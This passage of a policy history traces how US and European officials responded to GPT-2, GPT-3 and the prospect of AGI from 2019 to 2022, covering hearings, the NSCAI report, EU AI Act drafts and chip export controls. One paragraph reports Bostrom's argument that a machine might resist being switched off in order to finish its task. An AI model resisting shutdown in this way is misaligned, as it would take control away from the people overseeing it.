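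Sceptics reply that the existence of AGI research does not make AGI a national project. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China's leaders were racing towards AGI or superintelligence, and that claims of a race could help to start one. In 2025 Kyle Chan and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described a Chinese industrial policy that supported chips, power, data and skilled workers, chiefly to strengthen the economy. That August China's State Council launched an "AI Plus" initiative to spread the use of AI across industry, public services and daily life. It set targets for AI adoption but no comparable targets for reaching AGI, and the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 kept the emphasis on applications.

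Part of the disagreement is about translation. The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that helps with many tasks. The Politburo's statement is ambiguous for this reason. In May 2023 the Beijing city government issued measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and most of them concerned computing power, training data and uses for large models. A reader who always translates the phrase as AGI will find far more official interest in human-level machines than one who reads each document in context.

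The two sides also mean different things by "China". Some Chinese companies and scientists were certainly trying to build AGI, and the state funded at least one attempt, at Zhu's institute. It is much less clear that the central leadership prioritized AGI over its industrial goals. The government might have left a secret AGI project out of its published plans, but a project on the scale of the largest American training runs would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide.

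The evidence from before 2022 favours the sceptics. The 2017 plan set industrial targets, and the one state-backed institute with AGI in its name opened in 2020, too late to support Altman's reported claim to American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". The evidence after 2023 is more mixed, because the companies' aims and the state's support for large models increasingly overlapped. A government that only wants better factories may still fund AGI if the same models turn out to be the way to achieve both.

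## 2019 to 2021: large language models enter official discussions

In February 2019, two months before the European Commission's experts moved AGI into a footnote, OpenAI announced GPT-2, the successor to the language model that Brockman had mentioned to Congress the year before. Until then, witnesses who talked to legislators about general AI had to argue from trends, analogies and game-playing programs. GPT-2 could write a page of passable English on a subject a legislator chose, so people could discuss something they had seen. Officials mostly saw it as a tool for producing disinformation. OpenAI also told them in writing that GPT-2 was part of its research towards AGI, but hardly anyone asked about that.

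### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it learned from 8 million web pages, chosen because some users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to them and others had approved the links. Its only training task was to predict the next word.

Researchers then tested GPT-2 on tasks it had not been trained for. One test was to identify what a pronoun refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." GPT-2 got 70.7% right. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score more than 92%. GPT-2 could also summarise articles, answer questions and translate a little, though specialised systems did all of these better. OpenAI expected the scores to rise with more data and computing power.

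In June 2018, Brockman had little evidence that more computing gave any one system a broader range of skills. GPT-2 provided some of this evidence. Researchers enlarged an existing design and found that it had picked up several skills nobody had trained it for. The skills were still poor. GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on well-covered subjects such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable.

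### The staged release

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk. It therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. In February 2019 it released a version 8% of the full size, as MIT Technology Review reported. It then released a version about a quarter of the full size in May, a half-size version in August and the full model in November. OpenAI gave selected partners the larger versions early so they could study misuse and ways to detect machine-written text.

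*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) explains the delay as an attempt to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily each size of the model produced coherent text, whether anyone was already misusing it, and how soon others could build the same model. The company thought many groups could already train a model like the one it released that month.

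The delay could only be short because others could build similar models. In August, two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized model and estimated that training it would cost about $50,000 in rented computing. By November other developers had published larger models, and OpenAI said it was completing the staged release partly to give the field a full test case. Staging also depends on keeping the larger model secure. In 2022 the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion first offered it only through their own service, but the model leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

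OpenAI had no obligation to consult a government about releasing its models. Its February announcement thanks several academics for comments on drafts but mentions no briefing of officials. It said publicly that governments should consider measuring progress in AI capabilities and monitoring the spread of AI through society, so that laboratories and governments would have better evidence when deciding what to publish. OpenAI decided for itself when each model was safe enough to release and which outsiders could test it first. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* points out that such testers may hesitate to share unflattering results for fear of losing access, and suggests that a neutral board or federal auditors should choose them instead.

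### Was it a publicity stunt?

Many researchers saw OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 as advertising. Anima Anandkumar, who worked at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and stopping others from reproducing its work. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon considered GPT-2 a sound but ordinary advance that had set off mass hysteria. Journalists had tried the full model before the announcement, but most researchers could not. Several newspapers reported that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release.

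OpenAI replied that it was experimenting. It had written in the announcement that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" but that AI researchers would eventually have to work out publication norms, as biologists and computer security researchers had. The OpenAI Charter of 2018 had predicted that safety concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less. Employees later told the journalist Karen Hao, who profiled the company in 2020, that the decision followed careful internal discussion and was not a stunt.

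OpenAI's concern was probably sincere, given its earlier Charter and the internal discussion. But OpenAI also gained much attention, and it could have withheld the model without inviting reporters to try it. In November it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. That supports the critics' view that GPT-2 was fairly harmless, although the staged release may have helped a little to prevent misuse, as intended. OpenAI had a better argument in August, when it wrote that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time". If much stronger models are coming, it makes sense to practise on a weak one.

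### The House Intelligence Committee

On 13 June 2019, the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos and recordings made with AI. Jack Clark, by then OpenAI's policy director, submitted a long account of GPT-2. He wrote that OpenAI had developed it "as part of our technical research agenda toward artificial general intelligence". According to Clark, the researchers had used a well-understood method to train a simple system on a great deal of text, then studied "what capabilities emerged".

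If developers discover what a model can do only after training it, a government cannot learn its capabilities from their plans, so somebody has to test the finished model. Clark also admitted that OpenAI had not known how to gather evidence about the threat or weigh the threat against the benefits of publishing. He wanted the government to fund studies of how researchers in fields such as gene editing and nuclear materials anticipate misuse. He suspected large-scale regulation would be worth considering later, but for now he asked for better information.

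Nobody mentions GPT-2 or AGI in the 79-page transcript of the House Intelligence Committee's 2019 hearing, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"*. Adam Schiff, the California Democrat who chaired the committee, brought up machine-written text once, in his opening statement, when he imagined a troll farm flooding social media with false news stories. Clark included text in his spoken definition of synthetic media. After that, members asked about video, audio and the legal duties of social media companies. These questions were urgent because a crudely doctored video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had just received millions of views and a presidential election was 17 months away.

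Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, came closest to discussing the GPT-2 decision when he asked whether the algorithms behind deepfakes should be open-source or whether that had to stop immediately. David Doermann, who had run the Pentagon's programme for detecting faked media, said they should be open because adversaries would get them anyway and the public needed the tools. Stewart accepted this with some hesitation. He had ten seconds left for his next question, and Clark, whose employer was withholding GPT-2 at the time, did not get to answer the one about open-source algorithms.

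Will Hurd, who had asked in 2018 about the timeline for more general AI, now asked Clark and Doermann whether analysts could detect fakes pixel by pixel. Val Demings, a Florida Democrat, asked how intelligence agencies should forecast the technology. Clint Watts, a specialist in disinformation, recommended posting a liaison officer to Tel Aviv, where private companies were building many of the tools. Clark said forecasting was easier than Watts suggested, because the techniques were public and anyone could compile figures on how fast they were improving. He had said earlier that officials could have been doing this for several years. He was probably right about deepfakes, but his argument applied less well to his own company's work, because the company had just decided to publish less.

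### "We are the Neanderthal"

Clark testified to the House Science Committee on 26 June 2019, exactly a year after Brockman. The hearing was about ethics, and the other witnesses were Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute at New York University, Joy Buolamwini, who studied bias in face recognition at MIT, and Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Frank Lucas, the senior Republican, recalled in a written statement that the committee had examined AGI in the previous Congress. Most members now focused on bias, jobs and privacy instead.

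Clark repeated OpenAI's finding that training compute had risen 300,000-fold in six years. He wrote that this meant AI might progress faster than people intuitively expected, and that its technical weaknesses might grow along with it. He asked for a publicly funded service, similar to weather forecasting, to track AI's progress and effects. He didn't mention GPT-2, though it would have illustrated both conclusions.

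Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said the witnesses had offered 24 recommendations but had not addressed what would happen when AI was "running all the rest of our lives". He called this "the Skynet question". According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Clark answered that systems would become more capable and that people would at some point give them more autonomy. He said governments should therefore start testing existing systems so that institutions would be ready for powerful ones.

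Beyer then asked Buolamwini whether people should worry about machines becoming conscious. She thought the worry could distract from "dumb AI", and cited a study in which software for spotting pedestrians missed children more often than adults. Beyer agreed that this mattered but also asked for a recommendation about the long term. His interest seems to have been sincere, since he enrolled in a master's degree in machine learning in 2022, when he was in his seventies.

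Brad Sherman had asked the same committee about superhuman intelligence in 2003. He now compared the arrival of AI to the arrival of modern humans among the Neanderthals, "only we are the Neanderthal". He asked what share of AI research went to preventing machines from developing self-awareness and ambition, but nobody had a figure. Clark said OpenAI's safety team worked on keeping systems from meeting an objective in a harmful way, and that one approach was to have systems learn human values. "I don't want to be replaced by a really nice new form of intelligence," Sherman replied. He wanted a tool that did not seek to affect the world.

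Clark and Sherman described different aims for safety research. Sherman's is a serious one, because a machine with good values might still take decisions away from people, whereas a tool would leave decisions to them. But Sherman thought the danger came from a survival instinct, which he said animals have and washing machines lack. Bostrom argued that a machine needs no such instinct to resist being switched off, because it cannot finish its task once it is off, and Sherman's five minutes left no time to discuss this argument.

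He also told the witnesses that experts in that room in 2003 had predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2028. He slightly misremembered the exchange, in which he had asked about an intelligence beyond any known human, a much harder standard, and the earliest estimate was 25 to 30 years. When he invited the panel to offer a different date, nobody gave one. Whittaker questioned whether the test was valid, and Clark, the only witness whose employer was trying to build AGI, did not respond.

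Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, asked how federal agencies could detect deepfakes, and Clark said Congress could have discussed them two years earlier if anyone had been reading the research. Gonzalez then introduced a bill, which became law in December 2020, directing two federal science agencies to support research on faked content. The law was named after generative adversarial networks, a technique then popular for making images. Many later fakes were made with newer methods, but the law also covered other ways of synthesising content.

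Clark wrote that companies are cautious with governments that lack technical staff, because they fear that officials will misunderstand them and regulate badly. He told the committee that it should listen to him because OpenAI sold no products and could be blunter, though OpenAI began selling a product within a year.

### GPT-3 and the official documents

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and began selling access to it in June. It had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. A user could show it a few examples of a task, such as English phrases with their French translations, and it could often do the task without retraining. People who tried to tell its short news articles from human ones were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

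Oren Etzioni had told Hurd's subcommittee that a system able to work on many tasks without retraining would deserve a big prize, but was very far off. Only 27 months later, GPT-3 roughly did this. It was unreliable at arithmetic and reasoning, so Etzioni could reasonably have said it fell short, but anyone tracking his milestone should have noticed it.

GPT-3 also supports Brockman's conclusion better than it supports his forecast of growth in computing. It was much more general than AlphaGo Zero, but by OpenAI's figures, training it took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, roughly twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero. If the largest training runs had kept doubling every 3.5 months from October 2017, as he had forecast, they would have been more than 400 times as large as AlphaGo Zero's by the time of GPT-3.

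Government documents changed little in response to large language models. The US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*, published in March 2021, mentioned AGI much as officials had in 2016, as something that might match or exceed human understanding. Congress had recently ordered a plan for a national computing resource for academic researchers, which addressed the shortage Brockman described to Paul Tonko in 2018. Fei-Fei Li and Etzioni joined the task force for the plan. The plan was a response to the cost of research like GPT-3 and did not depend on any view of where that research was heading.

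In May 2021, Ben Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown published an early study for policymakers that tested how well GPT-3 could write disinformation. In one test, they showed people five short messages that GPT-3 had written against sanctions on China, and the share who opposed sanctions doubled. The researchers had picked the messages, so the result shows what a person and GPT-3 could do together. Buchanan, whose 2018 warning about AI safety no one in Congress had followed up, soon went to work at the White House.

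Governments were slow to respond because most were dealing with the pandemic in 2020, and anyone who wanted to try GPT-3 had to apply to OpenAI for access. Officials also thought of machine-written text as a disinformation issue, and no office was responsible for asking whether the same model was a sign of progress toward artificial general intelligence.

### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

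The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was the US body best placed to ask about AGI. Congress created it in August 2018, in the defence act that left out Senator Cantwell's definition of AGI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the 15 commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021).

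Several members of NSCAI came from companies that developed AI. Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business and Safra Catz ran Oracle. Three other members had testified with Brockman at the Senate hearing of November 2016: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Andrew Moore, who had since joined Google. No commissioner came from OpenAI or DeepMind, though Google owned DeepMind and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Jason Matheny, who had once worked at Bostrom's institute, had the closest ties of any member to research on long-term risk.

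It is hard to tell what else the commissioners heard from developers, because NSCAI held its early meetings in private until the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued. A federal judge ruled in December 2019 that NSCAI had to answer requests for its records, and in June 2020 that it had to open its meetings. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had an interest in NSCAI's recommendations, since a government that bought more AI would need more of the cloud computing they sold.

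The commissioners of the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) unanimously approved their final report and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* calls even electricity an inadequate comparison for AI and says that much about AI "remains to be discovered". The first eight chapters listed in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) cover threats, defence, warfare, autonomous weapons, intelligence, recruitment, confidence in AI systems, and democratic values.

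General AI had a marginal place in NSCAI's report of more than 700 pages. The commission included work towards more general systems among its research priorities but set its main deadlines for the government, calling for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. It also warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Neither timeframe depended on when AGI might arrive. NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director* describes members of Congress and their staff working with the commission to speed up the government's adoption of AI for national security.

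NSCAI wanted the US government to double its spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It proposed a White House council on technology, chaired by the vice president, and an academy to train digital specialists for public service. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but said that only humans should authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It also recommended subsidising American chip factories and working with the Netherlands and Japan to tighten limits on selling China the machines that make advanced chips. NSCAI proposed these limits to keep the United States ahead of China, though they might also have delayed AGI.

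The commissioners wanted NIST, the federal standards agency, to provide and keep updating standards and measurements for judging whether an AI system was trustworthy. Clark had been requesting something similar since 2018. The commissioners' tests were meant to show whether a system the government planned to use would work as intended. Watching for AGI would require testing systems the government had no plans to use, including some not yet for sale.

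NSCAI neglected AGI partly because its mandate was national security, though a machine that could do most intellectual work would be a major national security matter. Schmidt did discuss AGI directly in *The Age of AI*, which he published in November 2021 with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. The book used GPT-3 as one of its opening examples.

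### The Whittlestone and Clark proposal

Clark left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. That August, he and Jess Whittlestone, who worked at the Cambridge centre on existential risk that Price, Rees and Tallinn had founded, published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021). It set out in detail what Clark had been asking Congress for. They argued that governments kept being surprised by technologies such as face recognition and deepfakes that had been developing in public for years. Governments tracked inflation and traffic continuously, but they usually learned about AI by calling in a few experts after something had gone wrong.

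Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure two things, the first of which was AI systems already in use. NIST had shown how in 2019, when it tested more than a hundred face recognition systems, found that many worked less well for some groups of people, and published 1,200 pages of additional analysis. Governments could run such tests continuously to keep up with the changes companies make to their products after release.

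Whittlestone and Clark also proposed that governments monitor new capabilities. Officials would follow scores on standard tests, count research papers by subject and country, and estimate how much data, money and computing power went into the largest systems. They could then compare trends and, for example, spend more on network defence if AI for attacking computer networks was improving faster than AI for defending them. Whittlestone and Clark thought inputs such as computing power might give an earlier warning than test scores. They also cited "scaling laws", the finding that a model's errors fall in a regular way as developers add parameters, data and computing power.

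Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments set the aims and keep the central data and tools, while universities and companies could do some of the technical work under contract. They gave three reasons for keeping the core in government: the results would be more likely to reach policymakers, the state would gain staff who understood the technology, and it could reuse its tools for new questions while depending less on outsiders. They feared that companies would otherwise fund measurements that suited their own interests.

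They proposed starting with small pilot projects to limit the initial cost. Reading published papers is cheap, though it takes expertise. Testing robots is expensive because it needs a physical site and the machines break. Amazon ran a yearly contest for robots that pick items off shelves from 2015 to 2017, then dropped it, apparently because progress was slower than it had hoped. Keeping up with the largest models would be even more expensive, since a government might have to fund academic experiments that cost ten or a hundred times as much as before.

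The proposal's main weakness was the quality of the tests. Whittlestone and Clark suggested following SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks introduced in 2019 as a harder replacement for an earlier one. Two systems had already passed its human baseline in January 2021, seven months before they wrote, so it could no longer measure much further progress. Scaling laws have a related limit, because they predict how well a larger model will guess the next word but not which new skills will come with that improvement. In 2026, *The Closing Window* still said that benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

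Whittlestone and Clark also said governments should not seek internal company information that an ordinary customer could not see, though they allowed for confidential sharing about emerging security threats. This limit made the plan easier for companies to accept, but it left out unreleased models, which mattered most for AGI. A laboratory might have a model months before any customer could use it. OpenAI, where Clark had worked, withheld the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019.

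Whittlestone and Clark presented monitoring as a way to intervene "with a lighter touch than regulation", but they also wanted it to help governments check whether companies were obeying the law. They warned that without it, industry might end up assessing itself. Clark now worked for a company the government would be measuring, and a sceptic could add that developers tend to prefer measurement to rules. But a regulator would have had trouble writing good rules about general-purpose systems without measurements.

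The monitoring plan rarely mentioned AGI by name, referring instead to "broad-purpose systems" and "strategically transformative capabilities". This wording let officials support the plan without taking a position on when AGI might arrive. It also made it easy for governments to adopt only part of the plan, by funding tests for bias and leaving early warning for later. The British government promised more precise monitoring a month afterwards, but no government had a dedicated body for testing the most capable models until after ChatGPT. By then the argument had moved towards compulsory measures. *The Closing Window* calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, because a developer could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

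## 2021 to November 2022: from general discussion to rules and controls

While Whittlestone and Clark were asking governments to measure AI, officials in Brussels were drafting a law to regulate it, and a few people in the White House were trying to keep the best AI chips out of China. The law and the chip controls dealt with the kinds of models and hardware that OpenAI thought might lead to AGI. But officials didn't publicly cite the prospect of AGI as a reason for either one, so it takes some work to find out how much they were thinking about it.

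### A law about uses

The European Commission proposed its AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Act sorted AI systems by their intended use. A few uses, such as social scoring by governments, would be illegal, and most others would face few conditions or none. "High-risk" uses, such as hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets credit, fell in between. A company selling a system for one of these would have to manage its risks, check its training data, document how it worked and make sure people could oversee it.

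These duties depended on a system's "intended purpose", and a large language model has no single purpose. A start-up that used GPT-3 to rank job applicants, for example, would have chosen a high-risk use, so it would have had to show that the training data were suitable. But OpenAI had chosen the data and offered GPT-3 only over the internet, so the start-up could not have inspected the data or the model. The Commission had no category for such a system, although OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for ten months.

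The proposal then went to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate. The governments take turns holding the Council's presidency for six months, and the one in charge drafts the compromises. Slovenia went first. According to a Council progress report, 18 governments had sent written comments by then, and Slovenia's main change to the law's scope was to exclude national security.

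Slovenia proposed leaving general-purpose systems out of the AI Act. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the presidency's explanation that systems capable of tasks such as translating, answering questions and generating video "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Selling such a system would therefore create no duties under the Act, but a company that built one into a high-risk product would take on all the duties, even if it had not changed the system. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* found "lights and shadows" in the Slovenian draft, which also narrowed the definition of AI to exclude more traditional software.

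### France reverses the exclusion

France took over in January 2022 and reversed Slovenia's position. The new draft of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" for a high-risk purpose or as part of a high-risk product. The maker would have to meet most of the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, training data, documentation and accuracy, but not those on automatic logging and human oversight. It would also have to check its own compliance, keep the paperwork for ten years, and give other companies the information they needed to comply, while protecting its trade secrets.

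In the hiring example, OpenAI would have had to answer for the training data and the start-up for how it used the model. This division is sensible because each company would be responsible for what it controls. But the words "may be used" caused a difficulty, because someone could use GPT-3 for nearly anything on the high-risk list. France also specified that, for makers of general-purpose systems, the Act's references to a system's "intended purpose" should be read as its possible use as a high-risk system. OpenAI might have had to assess the risks of hiring, exam marking and credit decisions all at once, for customers it did not know.

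France proposed exempting makers that explicitly ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions, provided they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. They would also have to act if they found "statistically significant trends" of misuse. Under a generous reading, a company could avoid the rules by adding a paragraph to its terms of service, but a strict reading would exempt almost nobody, since any company selling a capable language model has reason to expect that some customers will ignore the instructions.

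A second exemption covered small and medium-sized companies, which under the EU's usual definition have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets. Anthropic was well below the employee limit in 2022 and would probably have qualified. The exemption makes sense for a start-up selling speech recognition, but a laboratory's headcount is a poor guide to what its models can do.

France defined a general-purpose system as one its maker meant to perform "generally applicable functions", such as recognising images or speech. This definition also did not measure capability, so a phone's dictation software counted as general-purpose just as GPT-3 did. According to a later Council of the EU note, the new provisions were meant to share responsibility more fairly among the companies involved in making an AI product. The governments were not trying to identify systems on the way to AGI.

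### Supporters, objectors and the December text

National governments discussed the French draft on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The draft doesn't identify which governments had wanted the reversal. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 open letter on AI research, was among the outside groups that lobbied to include general-purpose systems. It argued that excluding them would leave the costs to smaller European companies that built products on other people's models. The institute was also worried about AGI, but an argument about fairness to European business was more likely to persuade a trade ministry.

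Microsoft and Google, the most important corporate objectors, wanted the strictest duties to fall on whoever set out to use AI for a high-risk purpose (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). Their best argument was that only the customer knows what the system is for. This is true and supports making the customer responsible for the use, but it does not explain how a customer could check training data it has never seen. In October 2022 the US government also objected, in an informal paper sent to the Commission and some European governments and obtained by the news site Euractiv. American officials thought the risk-management duties would be very burdensome for makers of general-purpose systems and sometimes impossible to meet.

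The Czech Republic, which held the presidency in the second half of the year, found a compromise. The law would still cover general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk purposes, but no requirements would apply to them until the Commission had consulted the industry, assessed the likely effects and written separate rules on how to adapt the requirements. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the law took effect to do this. The compromise kept the exemptions for small companies and for makers that ruled out high-risk uses.

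Ministers adopted this text on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it was not a response to ChatGPT because their ambassadors had agreed on it on 18 November. Postponing the details was reasonable when so few officials had studied these models. It also meant that after a year of drafting, the governments had agreed that general-purpose systems needed rules but had not decided what those rules should be.

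### What OpenAI told the Commission

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, the month after the French draft, in the company's first such meeting there. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, which Perrigo obtained through freedom of information requests, OpenAI wanted the Commission to clarify how it classified risks and wanted to "know how they could help". The employees were concerned that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk, and that more and more systems would end up in that class by default.

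An unnamed Commission source told Perrigo that officials came away thinking OpenAI, like the larger technology companies, feared overregulation would hold back innovation. The employees had said they knew about the risks and were doing all they could to reduce them. They did not ask outright for lighter rules, but the source said they also "did not tell us what good regulation should look like."

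In September OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper on the Act. OpenAI later said that European policymakers had requested an overview of how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely. In the paper, the company said it prohibited images of specific individuals, told users when they were dealing with an AI, and was developing tools to detect machine-made pictures. It called its approach "industry-leading" and wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", but that it had capabilities people could use in high-risk ways.

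OpenAI also asked for several changes:

- It wanted legislators to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work. OpenAI thought the Act's rules on labelling were enough.
- It wanted to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for officials to assess it again.
- It wanted some uses in employment and education to escape the high-risk class, such as drafting a job description or writing exam questions for a teacher to choose from.

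Some of this was good advice. A company that finds its model giving dangerous instructions should be able to fix it the same day, and drafting a job advertisement is much less serious than rejecting an applicant. The amendment on human-like text would have covered nearly everything a language model writes. But a company that takes good precautions can probably meet a legal standard, so its precautions don't justify exempting it. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summarised the paper for Perrigo as "trust us to self-regulate". In 2015 Altman had told Musk that their laboratory would "aggressively support" all regulation.

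The paper's effect in 2022 is hard to judge. The Council's November compromise was easier on OpenAI than the French draft, but Microsoft, Google and the US government had asked for much the same thing.

The passages that Perrigo quotes do not mention AGI. This is understandable, since the officials were writing a law about uses of AI and had asked about a product on the market. Even so, the Commission was discussing GPT-3's legal class with employees of a company that had told Congress in 2018 that nobody could confidently rule out AGI within about five years.

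### The chip controls

The American measures restricted hardware. Clark had told Congress in 2018 that export controls did not really apply to AI, but the largest models now depended on specialised chips, mostly designed by Nvidia. In late August the Commerce Department told Nvidia and its competitor AMD that they would need licences to send certain chips to China, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*.

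Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the new approach on 16 September in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). Until then, the United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in important technologies. Sullivan said this was no longer enough for advanced chips and the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

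The general rules followed on 7 October, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The bureau is the Commerce Department's export control office. Its rules restricted three things:

- **Finished chips.** Exporters needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or computers containing them, and the bureau would normally refuse.
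- **Supercomputers.** Exporters also needed a licence for many other parts if they were going into a Chinese supercomputer.
- **Chip factories.** The bureau restricted equipment for Chinese factories that made advanced chips, and Americans needed a licence to help those factories at all.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips that Nvidia designs in California. The bureau claimed authority over chips made abroad if their production depended on American technology, as it does for nearly all advanced chips. The Trump administration had used the same authority in 2020 to cut off the Chinese company Huawei. Chris McGuire, who worked on the 2022 controls at the White House, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that his colleagues extended it to all of China, but only for certain chips.

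The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reasons for the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military planning, run autonomous military systems and watch its citizens. It also noted that China intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, the goal of its 2017 plan. The bureau treated AI as one of several things that powerful computers make possible.

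The technical limits suggest that AI mattered more than this list implies. The bureau multiplied the number of operations a chip could do each second by the length of the numbers it worked on, and restricted chips that scored 4,800 or more if they could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large models, scored 4,992 on the short numbers that neural networks use, but would have scored about 1,250 on the 64-bit numbers that physicists generally use to simulate nuclear explosions. The requirement for fast connections also fits large-scale training, in which thousands of chips must constantly share results. The bureau was evidently thinking about large neural networks when it set these limits, though a surveillance system or a military planner could use such networks too.

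In November Nvidia got round the rule by offering Chinese customers the A800, essentially an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. Ben Buchanan, who worked on the controls at the White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that with hindsight he would instead have chosen the measure the government adopted in 2023.

### Did officials have general AI in mind?

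Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he became convinced between 2018 and 2020, as researchers worked out the scaling laws, that computing power would decide who led in AI. He mentioned the 2020 paper on these laws by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic, and the release of GPT-3 that May. That summer, he argued in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. The article is the best evidence that he held this view before ChatGPT made it popular.

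Buchanan worked with a small group that included McGuire, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins. They spent 2021 and most of 2022 getting the rest of the government to agree, while their superiors were busy with the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine. In one meeting, someone told Buchanan, "you've worked out the theory, but what we're doing here is practice."

McGuire went further than Buchanan, telling the Council on Foreign Relations that their theory in 2021 and 2022 was that the scaling laws would hold and AI would improve exponentially. A model that could think as well as people, "even at niche tasks, let alone at every task", would then be extremely valuable for national security. Some colleagues were certain of this, while McGuire considered it a strong possibility but "not at all a guarantee".

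Buchanan nevertheless said that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He said that everything officials had said about nuclear weapons and code-breaking to justify the controls was true. McGuire similarly argued that the policy would be worthwhile whether or not the scaling laws held. White House officials had used a similar argument in 2016 to set aside the question of superintelligence. In 2022, the argument allowed both people who expected very powerful AI and people who had never thought about it to support the same rule.

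McGuire's claim that the policy would be worthwhile either way is too strong. The controls reduced American companies' sales, gave China another reason to build its own chip industry, and made cooperation between the two countries harder. Nvidia objected at the time that it would lose a lot of money. Someone who thought AI would improve slowly could reasonably have decided that the harms outweighed the benefits.

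Sullivan's views are harder to establish. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he recalled a "conviction" he had held before ChatGPT that AI would transform basically everything and that computing power was central to it. His September 2022 speech was more restrained. He named three important families of technology and placed AI in one of them, with microelectronics and quantum computing. The other two were biotechnology and clean energy.

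The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* reports that in 2022 Sullivan ran an exercise from the White House Situation Room on how an AI race with China might turn out, including "possibly even the arrival of AGI". The quoted phrase is the reporter's, and the results are classified. Sullivan added that the scenarios assumed the export controls would continue, which suggests that officials had at least decided on the controls before the exercise. It is therefore little evidence of why they chose them.

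All these recollections date from 2025 or later, when it was flattering to have foreseen the importance of AI and the controls needed defending. The officials agree, but they were colleagues. Buchanan's account is the most credible, partly because of the 2020 article and partly because he declines to claim that the controls were about AGI. In a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, excerpted in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, he said he and his colleagues had been building a foundation for something "not going to arrive during our time in office".

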